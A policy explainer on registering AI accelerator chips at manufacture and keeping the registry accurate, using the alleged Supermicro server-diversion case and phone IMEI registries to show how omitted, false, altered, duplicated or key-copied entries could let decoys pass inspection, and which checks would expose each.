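# Recording Chip Identities at Manufacture and Keeping the Registry Honest

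## Chip identifiers, reference values and registries

A chip registry lists individual computer chips so that an inspector can later identify any one of them. Each chip has an identifier that distinguishes it from every other chip, which may be a serial number on the casing, a number fixed in the silicon, a secret key, or a pattern of tiny irregularities left over from manufacture. The registry entry for a chip holds a reference value, which is either a copy of the identifier or the data needed to check it. Most of the chips at issue are AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The United States restricts where these chips may go, and some researchers want states to agree on how many anyone may hold. A registry helps with either aim only if its entries were accurate when made and have stayed accurate since.

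### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". According to the Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for that company's own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

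The buyer still had to show auditors a warehouse full of servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers to fool the company's own compliance team. That team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space, according to Nonproarchive's summary, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

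Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the US Department of Commerce sent its own inspector. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies and their boxes. The Department of Justice links the sticker work only to this inspection, not to all of the thousands of dummies. In a December 2024 investigation, the news site The Information had already found that smugglers duplicated the serial numbers of servers in China and attached them to other machines before inspections, according to Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee.

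Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). As of August, Liaw's trial was set for March 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. By December 1, EconoTimes reported that he was due in court on May 3, 2027, and that Chang was still at large. The claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it says a board-led investigation found no evidence that its current senior management knew of the scheme.

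If the account of the hair dryer is accurate, the scheme worked because a serial number on a sticker can be removed from its server. Supermicro's records could still have been entirely correct, with every serial number belonging to a real server of the right model, sold to the buyer on the invoice. The solution is an identifier that does not come off, and engineers have several.

Better identifiers do not protect against false reference values. If someone entered a cheap chip's permanent identifier in the record of an expensive one, an inspector could read the identifier from the silicon, find that it matches the registry exactly, and still be looking at the wrong chip. Only a check on how the record was created, and on what has happened to it since, can catch the error.

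### Why track single chips

The United States put export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Enforcing them requires knowing where chips go after they are sold, which is hard because of how they are made and sold. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made in other countries, where US law enforcement can't easily reach. The designers often don't sell to the final user either. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and can be diverted at each sale.

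Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. In physical chips, the estimate is about 466,000. The 90 percent interval for H100-equivalents is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because of how the researchers made the estimate.

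Epoch AI estimated the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left legitimate channels or went missing, about half of them from the Supermicro case. The researchers discounted that figure for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered schemes by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese gray-market sellers by the volume each one seems to handle, and gave 700,000. The detection rate in the first method is close to a guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI lets it range from 10 to 80 percent, so the estimate's interval is more trustworthy than its median.

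Other evidence also suggests that chips are being smuggled. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. According to a trade-data analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

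All of these figures are totals, which can't be used to trace individual chips. Bloomberg's reporters, whose figures Epoch AI uses, found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalog of servers at the company's sites came to about 86,000. The other roughly 50,000 may be in China, in crates, or in a building that nobody visited, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none were diverted. If a registry held each processor's identifier, investigators who found even one of the missing processors in a Chinese data center could trace it back to its sale.

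Proposals for international limits on computing power also need chip identifiers. The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) describes a plan by researchers at Cambridge University, OpenAI and GovAI, an AI policy research organization, to give each chip a unique identifier and create an international registry. Producers and sellers would have to report every transfer and how much computing power each state and company controls, with regular audits and possibly caps. Suppose a state under such a cap declares two sites with a thousand chips at each. It could move the same thousand chips between sites overnight to show inspectors at both, while running the other thousand in secret. Identifiers would expose this because inspectors at the second site would find numbers they had already recorded at the first.

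Under export controls, the cheat is usually a buyer or broker who receives the chip after others have made the records. Under a treaty, it could be a state with influence over the factory, the chip company and the record-keepers, and such a state could tamper with the reference values themselves.

### From wafer to server

Nvidia is the chipmaker for the H100 accelerator, meaning that it designs and sells the chip, but it has no factory that can make it. It sends the design to a foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Each copy of the circuit sits on a rectangle of the wafer called a die, and an H100 die is so large that only about sixty fit on a wafer. The work takes months, and the wafer stays with the foundry throughout.

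The next step is wafer test. A machine lowers fine needles onto the contacts of each die, runs electrical tests and records which dies work. Many are partly defective, and the chipmaker can have the faulty blocks switched off and sell the die as a lesser model, so neighboring dies on a wafer may become different products. Wafer test is also an early chance to write permanent data into the die. The tester can blow fuses, microscopic links that a pulse of current permanently changes. The pattern of blown and intact fuses can encode a number, often one that identifies the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Either the foundry does this testing or the wafers go to a test house, a company that packages and tests chips for others.

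A saw cuts the wafer into dies, and a packaging line mounts the good ones in packages with stacks of high-bandwidth memory from separate makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC does much of this packaging for Nvidia's accelerators itself. An H100 contains one compute die, while the newer B200 contains two. Each die can carry its own fused number, so whoever sets up a registry has to decide what counts as one chip.

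In final test, a test house such as Taiwan's King Yuan Electronics puts the finished package in a socket, runs it hot under load and confirms which model it can be sold as. A contract manufacturer such as Foxconn or Wistron then solders the package to a circuit board with its power supply and gives the board a serial number. Finally, a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell fits the boards, often eight accelerators together, into a chassis and adds a serial number for the whole machine. The label with that number is the one allegedly moved with a hair dryer. By this point a foundry, a test house, a board maker and a server maker have all handled the chip, but Nvidia may not have.

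Dies can also leave the foundry and sit in another company's hands for a long time before they become accelerators. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, traces much of Huawei's output of Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 2025 to a "die bank", its term for a stock of dies that TSMC had made. A registry that starts with finished products has no entry for these dies until then.

### Four kinds of identifier

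A printed serial number is a string of characters on a sticker or etched into a surface. Anyone can read it without tools and copy it with a label printer.

A number fused into the die stays with that die. Software reads it once the chip has power, so a dummy server built from non-working replicas cannot report one. But the number is not secret, and an inspector who checks only the number could not tell the real chip from a device built or programmed to report the same one.

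A device key lets a chip prove its identity. The chip holds a secret key that never leaves it, and anyone may know the matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random number that has never been used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that secret key. Because the number is new each time, an impostor can't reuse a recorded answer and would have to extract the secret key from the silicon. The chipmaker normally vouches for the public key with a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine device of a given type.

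A physical fingerprint comes from manufacturing variation, such as the grain of a surface or slight differences between transistors from one chip to the next, rather than being written to the chip. Circuits called physically unclonable functions (PUFs) turn this variation into digital output. A simple PUF uses ordinary memory cells, many of which tend to settle to either 0 or 1 at power-up because of tiny mismatches inside each cell. A thousand cells give a pattern that another chip is very unlikely to share. Two readings of the same chip differ a little, because some cells are nearly balanced and heat or age can change the value they settle to.

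### Enrollment and verification

Checking a chip's identity takes two steps, which may happen years apart. In enrollment, someone measures or creates the identifier for the first time and records the reference value. In verification, an inspector examines the chip again and compares the result with the record.

| Identifier | What enrollment puts in the registry | What verification compares |
|---|---|---|
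| Printed serial number | The characters, with model and buyer | The label on the item with the recorded characters |
| Fused number | The number read from the fuses | A fresh readout with the recorded number |
| Device key | The public key, usually with its certificate | A signature on a new random number with the public key |
| Physical fingerprint | A measurement, or a set of inputs and the chip's responses to them | A new measurement with the old one, allowing for noise |

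An inspector who measures an identifier directly accepts the chip if *d*(*m*, *r*) ≤ *t*, where *m* is the new measurement, *r* is the reference value, *d* is the number of places where they differ and *t* is the tolerance. The tolerance is zero for serial and fused numbers but has to be larger for a fingerprint. For example, if two readings of a 1,000-bit pattern differ in about 50 places when they come from one chip and about 500 when they come from different chips, a tolerance of 250 easily separates the two cases. A device key needs no tolerance, since the signature either matches the public key or doesn't.

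The inspector controls only *m*. The value *r* came from someone else, perhaps at a test house on another continent, and under the rule it is correct by definition. If *r* really came from chip B while the entry describes chip A, B will always pass and A will always fail. A's failure would reveal the error, but only if somebody presents A for inspection, which a smuggler who has sold A elsewhere will never do.

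Other checks, such as those on a chip's location, also depend on *r*. Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his colleagues judged the most cost-effective way to locate exported chips to be timing how long signals take to travel between the chip and trusted servers. This timing can put an upper bound on how far away the responding device is, but the inspector has to rely on the registry to establish that the device is the H100 on the export license and not another chip whose key is recorded in the H100's entry.

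## How a faulty registry lets a substituted chip pass

Suppose a data center declares 10,000 AI accelerators of one model, each with a device key and an accurate entry in the registry. The owner wants to divert 500 of them, perhaps to a secret site or to a buyer who can't get an export license. We can use this example to count the false records that each kind of cheating needs.

If the registry is accurate and the owner replaces 500 of his 10,000 chips with decoys (cheaper devices that look right from outside), an inspector who tests every slot gets 9,500 correct signatures and 500 failures. A random sample would also turn up some decoys, provided it is large enough and the inspector picks the slots. Who picks the slots matters in practice. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that Chang worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits, according to Nonproarchive.

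A faulty registry can turn the 500 failures into passes. A cheat with a decoy in the slot can change either the reference value *r* or the inspector's new measurement *m*. Changing *r* means putting the decoy's own identifier in the registry, at enrollment or afterwards, which takes one false record per decoy. Changing *m* means making the decoy return the genuine chip's response, which is possible without any false records if two chips share an identifier or if someone has copied a secret key. A chip with no entry is a separate case, because the inspector has no *r* to compare with *m*.

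### Chips with no entry

A chip can miss enrollment by accident or on purpose. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a foundry that uses the chipmaker's layout to make extra chips for the black market. The extra chips have the same specifications as the originals, but the foundry has no obligation to test them as thoroughly. A test house could get a similar result by reporting good chips as scrap.

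If a chip has no registry entry, its disappearance goes unnoticed, because inspectors don't look for chips that aren't on the list. Suppose an owner has 10,500 chips but only 10,000 have entries. The owner can move the other 500 anywhere without needing decoys, because the inspector will find all 10,000 declared chips present and genuine. Arms control has the same problem with warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014) treats undeclared warheads as a separate problem from checking the declared ones. Checking declared items can't reveal undeclared ones, so evidence of undeclared chips has to come from outside the data center, for example from a count of how many the foundry made.

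But a missing entry lets a decoy pass only if the inspector has to accept unlisted chips as clerical omissions. Suppose the owner has only 10,000 chips, 500 of which have no entries, and he replaces those 500 with decoys. The inspector finds 9,500 matches and 500 objects that match nothing. If unlisted chips don't count, the owner is 500 short of his declaration and has gained nothing from the gap in the registry. But the inspector could easily have to accept them, because if the registry has known gaps, some honest owners will have genuine chips with no entries, and on paper a decoy looks just like one of these.

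The owner needs both the gap in the registry and the inspector's leniency. If all 10,000 chips had entries and he replaced 500 of the chips with unlisted decoys, a lenient inspector might excuse the decoys, but 500 entries would have no matching chips. The inspector would notice this only by picking entries from the registry and asking to see those chips. One who only picks slots in the building and tests whatever is in them could excuse every decoy and never find out that listed chips were gone.

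Real omissions are also hard to tell from invented ones, because the explanation usually comes from the owner's people. According to AsiaOne, the Supermicro indictment alleges that Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the December 2025 inspection, when the servers were already in China.

Phone registers show that regulators can face strong pressure to make exceptions. Each mobile phone should have its own International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number that the network reads when the phone connects. Bangladesh switched on a national register of IMEIs on January 1, 2026, and discovered that millions of phones had fake or duplicate numbers. The government marked these numbers "grey" instead of blocking them, to avoid sudden disruption, according to Dhaka Tribune's *NEIR uncovers massive use of clone, fake IMEI phones across networks* (2026). Phone traders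 had surrounded the regulator's office in December, and the regulator then postponed the launch by 15 days. A group of them vandalized the office on launch day, as bdnews24 reported in *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026). A data-center owner with 500 unlisted accelerators and paying customers would probably complain through lawyers, but the inspector would still have to choose between enforcing the registry and making an exception.

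Inspectors can avoid the choice by testing whether each unlisted chip is the declared model. Decoys would fail this test. If a chip passes, inspectors could enroll it in the registry on the spot and ask the chipmaker why it had no entry.

### Decoys enrolled as genuine chips

A more ambitious cheat puts the decoys in the registry from the start. Suppose 500 accelerators skip enrollment and 500 cheap devices with working keys are enrolled in their place. The registry then has 10,000 entries, 500 of them false. When the inspector sends a random number to each registered device, all 10,000 return correct signatures. The chipmaker's certificates don't expose the swap, because the chipmaker relied on the test house's reports when it signed them.

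Comparing totals doesn't catch the substitution either. The foundry made 10,000 good chips and the registry has 10,000 entries, because the cheat enrolled each decoy in place of a genuine chip. The totals would reveal the fraud only if he had enrolled the decoys as well as the genuine chips, which would have left 500 more entries than chips made.

A test of the chip's type would catch the substitution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists confirming that a declared warhead is a warhead as one requirement and identifying each warhead uniquely as another. A registry match addresses only identity. Type is easier to test for an accelerator than for a warhead, because a warhead's design is secret. The inspector can time a large calculation, or fill the chip's memory with random data and request parts of it back. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and a cheap device will either run out of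 space or take far too long. The inspector has to disconnect the machine from the network first, since a decoy could otherwise relay the task to a genuine accelerator elsewhere. X-raying or opening a few packages would be slower but harder to fool.

False enrollment on a large scale has happened with phones. In October 2022 someone illegally uploaded 191,965 IMEIs to the register at Indonesia's Ministry of Industry over about ten days, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Criminal Investigation Board of INP Arrests 6 Suspects in Illegal IMEI Cases*. The suspects also sold IMEI "unblocking" online while posing as the ministry. Police arrested six people, including one civil servant from the ministry and one from customs, as The Online Citizen reported in *Indonesian police busts illegal IMEI mafia network* (2023). The phones were apparently real, so they weren't decoys in the sense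 used here, but their entries falsely implied that they belonged in the register.

Indonesia's case suggests that uploading many false records is not very difficult. The uploads averaged about 19,000 a day, and at that rate 500 would take around forty minutes. For chips, it would be harder to get 500 decoys onto a production line unnoticed, which probably requires several people at the test house to cooperate. The Indonesian investigation began with a complaint from the ministry, but the police report dates from February 2023, four months after the uploads.

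### Entries altered later

Someone who can edit the registry can get substituted chips past inspection without an accomplice at the test house. Suppose all 10,000 entries were accurate at enrollment. An administrator later replaces 500 of the reference values with those of decoys, and the owner installs the decoys. An inspector who then checks the chips against the registry finds 10,000 matches, as if the decoys had been enrolled from the start.

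The edited entries were once correct, so a copy of the registry made before the edit, and kept where the administrator can't reach it, will differ from the current version in 500 places. If the record-keepers use an append-only log, in which nobody can change or remove an entry without detection, each new value has to appear as a new entry, and anyone reading the log can see that the recorded identities of 500 chips at one site changed. Neither the copy nor the log would help against a decoy enrolled at the start, because the false value would be in the oldest records too.

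Device keys make this sort of edit harder if each entry includes the chipmaker's certificate. The administrator would then need 500 certificates for the decoys' keys, and can't produce them without the chipmaker's signing key. A fused number or a fingerprint lacks this protection unless someone signed the record when they made it. Under a treaty, a state might control both the registry and the chipmaker. The certificates would then be little obstacle, and a copy of the registry held abroad would matter more.

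Someone altering the registry might also pass the changes off as repairs. Owners replace accelerators that fail, so the registry for a large data center will have many legitimate changes. Inspectors can check claimed replacements by tracing both the new chips and the old ones. If an owner replaced 500 broken accelerators, the chipmaker should have a record of supplying 500 new ones, and the broken ones should be in a returns warehouse or a scrapyard.

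### Two chips with one identity

An identifier distinguishes a chip from all others only if no other chip has it. Phone makers have broken this rule on a large scale. In June 2020, police in Meerut, in northern India, said that about 13,500 phones in the country were running on the same IMEI. They found this by accident, after an officer gave the cyber crime unit his phone because it still wasn't working properly after a repair, according to Udayavani's *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked* (2020). Commsrisk's *Indian Police Find Same IMEI Used by 13,557 Handsets from Chinese Manufacturer* puts the count at 13,557 and identifies the maker as Vivo. Police opened a fraud case against the manufacturer and its service center, though they said it looked like negligence at first sight.

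Bangladesh's figures are much larger and much less certain. The new register linked one IMEI, a string of nines, to about 39.1 million records over ten years. Another 586,331 devices used a single zero, and three more ordinary-looking numbers had between 1.5 and 2 million devices each, according to bdnews24. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the government's special assistant for information technology, explained that the 39.1 million counts combinations of identity document, phone number and IMEI, so one phone with three successive SIM cards could count three times. TBS Graduates reported in *We assumed widespread use of cloned, fake phones* that some of the devices may be security cameras or similar equipment. The number of phones is therefore unknown, but the networks clearly accepted nonsense values for years. A register that refused malformed numbers, and numbers already in use, would have stopped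 these at the first attempt.

The owner of the 10,000 chips needs his 500 decoys to carry 500 different numbers, copied from the chips that left. If the decoys all had the same number, an inspector scanning the whole building would see the repeats immediately. With the copied numbers, the inspector reads 10,000 different numbers, all on the list. Every entry in the registry is correct, and nobody has had to change it. If the numbers are fused into the chips, the owner only needs decoys that he can program to report any number. If the numbers are on stickers, he can loosen the stickers with a hair dryer and move them to the decoys.

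To expose a duplicate number, someone has to see both devices that carry it. Phone networks are well placed to do this because a phone reports its IMEI when it registers, and the network can turn away a phone that has been reported stolen, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An accelerator at a secret site doesn't have to report to anyone, so the inspector will see only the decoy. Searching for repeats works better for chips at declared sites, especially if inspectors visit the sites on the same day, and better still if all the records are in one place. The duplicates in Bangladesh were found when the country's operators uploaded more than three billion records to one system. If each chipmaker or country kept its own chip registry, the same number could remain undetected in two of them indefinitely.

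A foundry could fuse the same identity number into two genuine accelerators, then send one to the data center and the other to a secret site. Tests of speed and memory would catch a cheap decoy, but both of these chips would pass. Only a count of the chips produced would show that there were more chips than numbers.

Duplicates also cause trouble after someone has found them. India's Department of Telecommunications complained in *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App in mobile handsets* (2025) that spoofed IMEIs let the same number work in different devices in different places at once, which makes it hard to act against the number. If a thief had stolen one of the Meerut phones, blocking its IMEI would have cut off more than 13,000 other people. According to the user manual for India's CEIR, the national register of phone identities, the register blocks a stolen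 phone's IMEI on every network after a theft report, but puts the other subscribers already using that number on an "override list" so that their phones keep working. The manual says that the networks allow cloned phones because so many are active. A chip registry with enough duplicates would need similar exceptions, and a decoy could be hidden under any of them.

### Secrets copied at enrollment

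Device keys are supposed to prevent this kind of duplication, since a decoy can't sign for a chip without its secret key. They fail if someone copies the secret before the chip leaves the factory. Raj and colleagues include a malicious testing facility that steals chip IDs and cryptographic material among their threats. The easiest opportunity comes when a machine at the test house creates the keys and writes them into the chips, because the machine then has every secret, and one person with a copy of its files could impersonate the whole production run. (One maker of identity cards did create keys outside the cards.)

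The owner loads 500 of the copied keys into decoys. The inspector sends a fresh random number to each slot and gets 10,000 correct signatures. Here the registry has no false, missing or altered records, and each public key belongs to a genuine accelerator, so even a thorough audit of the registry would find nothing wrong.

If a registry stores secrets, counterfeiters can use it to copy chips. In the design by Raj and colleagues, a cloud database holds chip IDs and cryptographic keys together, so anyone who copied the database could impersonate any chip in it. A registry of public keys doesn't have this problem, because a public key can check signatures but can't make them. Physical fingerprints are vulnerable if the registry stores a list of the chip's responses, since someone who copies the list can program a decoy to repeat them. A chipmaker could also design a fingerprint circuit to be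 predictable.

Location checks can miss a substituted chip if a decoy holds the genuine chip's key. IAPS suggests that a registry should record each chip's identifier, buyer and place of deployment, and that checking signal travel times against the registry would make large-scale cheating much harder. It reasons that an owner who delays signals to disguise a chip's position probably has to keep the chip within several hundred kilometers of the declared site to avoid detection. But IAPS also says that the whole method depends on the chip keeping its key secret. A decoy with the key can sit at the declared address and answer on time while the genuine chip runs on another continent.

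If the test house can copy a chip's key, the inspector needs evidence that doesn't come from the key. A type test would catch a cheap decoy, and so would a second identifier recorded by someone else. For example, the buyer or a treaty organization could photograph the surface grain of each package on delivery, since copying the key wouldn't reproduce the grain. It would be better for the chip to create its own key and never release the secret, because the test house would then have nothing to copy.

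Investigators might also seize one of the 500 missing chips abroad. What they learn depends on how the owner cheated. If the chip's key or number is in a decoy at the data center, the seized chip matches an entry listing it there, and the owner has to explain how it can be in two places. If someone altered the entry, the current registry won't list the chip, but an old copy will, along with the name of the data center. If nobody ever enrolled the chip, no version of the registry will identify the owner, and investigators have to work from the foundry's production records and the chipmaker's sales.

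For the data center that declares 10,000 chips and wants to move 500, the faults compare as follows:

| Fault | False records needed | Consequence | Revealing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine chips missing from the registry | None, but 500 omissions | Unlisted chips can vanish unnoticed; decoys pass in their place only if inspectors excuse unlisted chips | Compare foundry output with entries; test the type of every unlisted chip |
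| Decoys enrolled as genuine | 500 false entries at enrollment | All 10,000 slots match, and totals agree with production | Test speed and memory with the network disconnected; X-ray or open some packages |
| Reference values altered later | 500 changed entries | All 10,000 slots match | Compare with an older copy or an append-only log; check the chipmaker's signatures |
| One identity held by two chips | None, but 500 shared identifiers | All 10,000 slots show different, listed identifiers | Search pooled records for repeats; inspect sites on the same day; test type; count production in case both chips are genuine |
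| Secrets copied at enrollment | None, but 500 copied keys | All 10,000 slots give correct signatures, even in a location check | Test type; compare a second identifier that another party recorded |

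## Who makes the first record, and at which step of manufacture

Every fault in the table above, except later edits to the registry, can arise before a chip leaves the factory. How easily it arises depends on how early someone records the chip's identifier and whether that person would profit from a false record.

### Choosing the step

Enrollment could happen at wafer test, after packaging, at final test, or when a server maker installs the chip. To illustrate with invented yields, suppose a chipmaker orders 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each. Of the 60,000 dies, 40,000 pass wafer test and 38,000 become finished accelerators.

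If the foundry enrolls every die at wafer test, the registry starts with 60,000 entries. At that point each die still has a fixed place on the wafer, so an omission leaves a visible gap in the wafer map. Nobody has had much time to swap anything either. Dies in long storage, like those in Huawei's die bank, would be registered the whole time.

Recording dies at wafer test creates 22,000 entries for dies that never become accelerators. Somebody has to close each of these entries with a reason, usually a failed test, and a test house can keep 500 good dies for itself by recording them as failures. To catch this, someone has to inspect the rejects. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. An entry made at wafer test also can't identify the final product, because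 the chipmaker may still sell the die as a lesser model.

A record made after packaging can cover the whole package that an inspector will later find in a server, including both dies of a B200 and their memory. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) describes a fingerprint circuit that runs through the interposer, the slab of wiring on which the dies sit. Enrollment ties each die's identity to that fingerprint, so a die moved to another package should no longer match. *InterPUF* reports only simulated tests of the fingerprint. If enrollment waits until after packaging, dies lost between the foundry and the packaging line never get an entry.

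At final test the chip runs under load, so one session can record the identifier and measure speed and memory. If the operator is honest, a decoy is unlikely to get into the registry. The registry receives 38,000 entries with almost no scrap among them, but it has no record of dies that never reached final test. It would look the same if 45,000 dies had passed wafer test and 5,000 of them had disappeared before final test.

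Server assembly is the easiest step at which to make the first record, because a server maker can read the identifiers of all eight accelerators in a machine at once and link them to the chassis and the invoice. It also requires trusting the most people. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder and a manager at the server maker, whose positions could let them influence which identifiers went on the list.

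The registry could take records at two steps. The foundry could record each die's fused number at wafer test, and the test house could read it again at final test and add the device key and the model. The 60,000 dies would then have to equal 38,000 accelerators plus 22,000 rejects that somebody can show. To swap a chip between the two steps, a cheat would need either false records from both companies or a decoy that reports the missing die's number and passes the speed test.

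### Choosing the party

A false record is more likely to be discovered if it costs somebody money. A foundry that makes extra chips and sells them privately takes sales from the chipmaker, so the chipmaker has a good reason to look for them. The chipmaker loses nothing when a buyer diverts chips it has paid for, and may lose a customer if it looks too hard.

| Who enrolls | What they could falsify | What they would gain | Who could notice |
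|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Omit chips, or certify decoys | Sales that no license permits, or favor with its own government | The foundry, from its count of good dies; inspectors who test chip type |
| Foundry | Omit extra dies, or fuse one number into two dies | Dies to sell privately | The chipmaker, if it monitors production; anyone who finds both chips |
| Test house | Report good chips as scrap, enroll decoys in their place, or copy keys | Genuine chips for the black market | The chipmaker, from a high scrap rate or missing rejects; a customer who receives a decoy |
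| Buyer | Enroll decoys on delivery, or report chips as never delivered | Genuine chips to hide or resell | The chipmaker, from its list of identifiers shipped |
| Regulator | Omit chips bound for a favored company or agency | Computing power that other states don't know about | The chipmaker; other states, if they hold its sales records |
| Treaty inspectors | Omit or alter entries for their home government, or for a bribe | An advantage for that government, or money | Inspectors from rival states working beside them |
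| Several together | Only what all of them agree to falsify | A share of the proceeds | Outsiders who test chips; a participant who talks |

The buyer is the worst choice as sole enroller, because under export controls the buyer is usually the suspect. A buyer's signature on delivery is still useful, because an honest customer who paid for an accelerator and received a decoy will notice within hours. A test house that enrolls 500 decoys therefore needs a dishonest customer to accept them.

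Aarne and Petrie's proposal makes this harder to arrange. They want to attach a "guarantee processor", a security chip that can prove how people have used an AI chip, and they suggest giving each customer a random selection of the finished devices. If the dishonest customer buys 10,000 chips out of a production run of 100,000, random allocation will send them only about 50 of the 500 decoys, and the other 450 will go to people who complain.

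Inspectors would also pull a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for long testing and detailed imaging. If they sample each device with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad ones is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At one in a thousand, Aarne and Petrie calculate a 63 percent chance of catching at least one device from a bad batch of 1,000. The same formula gives only 39 percent for 500 decoys. Sampling six in a thousand would raise that to 95 percent, which means examining about 60 of a data center's 10,000 chips.

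### Enrolling chips on an untrusted test floor

The table lists three ways a test house could cheat, and hardware researchers have tried to design enrollment so that it requires less trust in the test house. CITADEL, a 2025 design by Raj and colleagues, adds a small security processor to the chip. One threat they consider is a test house that copies a chip's identity during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit.

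In CITADEL the chip creates its own identity. Fingerprint circuits in several parts of the chip each produce a response, and the security processor combines the responses with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. It then applies the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit value that nobody can practically reverse:

ID = SHA-256(*R*₁ ⊕ *R*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *R*ₙ)

While one part of the chip sends its response, the security processor holds the other parts in reset so they can't read it from the shared wiring. The chip encrypts the ID before sending it to the registry. Registration fails if the ID is already there. Otherwise, the registry's ledger records that the chip has registered, and the system will not serve another registration request for that chip.

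The encryption key comes from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer on the test floor that stores secrets and controls the chip during registration. Raj and colleagues compare it to a cash machine, because a thief can break it but can't make it give false information. The module also needs a key from the product's maker before it can move a chip from the testing stage to the packaging stage, so the test house can't move the chip on alone.

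The ledger would expose a copied identity only if both chips tried to register. If a test house registered the counterfeit first and then submitted the genuine chip, the second request would fail, and someone outside the test house would have to ask why. A thief would more likely keep the genuine chip off the tester. To guard against this, CITADEL has the designers scramble some of the chip's circuits so that they work only after receiving a particular sequence of inputs, which the chip gets only after it registers. A test house that reported a good chip as scrap would have a locked chip. But each design has only one unlocking sequence, so a leak would presumably unlock every copy.

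The secure module can't detect whether the object in the socket is an accelerator, so someone would still have to run a type test. The security subsystem takes up less than a square millimeter even in an old 45-nanometer process, which is tiny compared with an accelerator. But the designers tested silicon area, power and delay, which provide little evidence of how enrollment would hold up against a dishonest operator.

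Both research designs rely on a trusted point. Tashdid and colleagues assume that no company in the supply chain is fully trustworthy, but they also assume that enrollment happens in a trusted environment. Raj and colleagues shrink that environment to one sealed box. This is an improvement because one box is easier to guard than a building full of testers, but someone still has to build the box, deliver it and hold its keys.

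### The Clipper chip's two agents

The US government dealt with the same problem by having people from different agencies in the room. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that would let police with legal authorization decrypt calls. Each chip held its own 80-bit secret key, and the government split a copy between two escrow agents so that neither could decrypt anything alone.

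Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, described the plan three days after the announcement. One person from each escrow agency would enter a vault at Mykotronx, the company that programmed the chips, and type an 80-bit secret into a laptop. The laptop would encrypt the chip's serial number in three different padded forms, using both secrets, and take two 80-bit values from the result, *U*₁ and *U*₂. The chip's key was

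*U* = *U*₁ ⊕ *U*₂

Someone who has only *U*₁ learns nothing useful about *U*, because each possible *U*₂ gives a different key. One agent left with a disk of *U*₁ values and the other with a disk of *U*₂ values. A third disk, with the complete keys, went into the programming equipment. At the end, the participants discarded any information left in the vault and might also destroy the laptop. A session covered about 300 chips.

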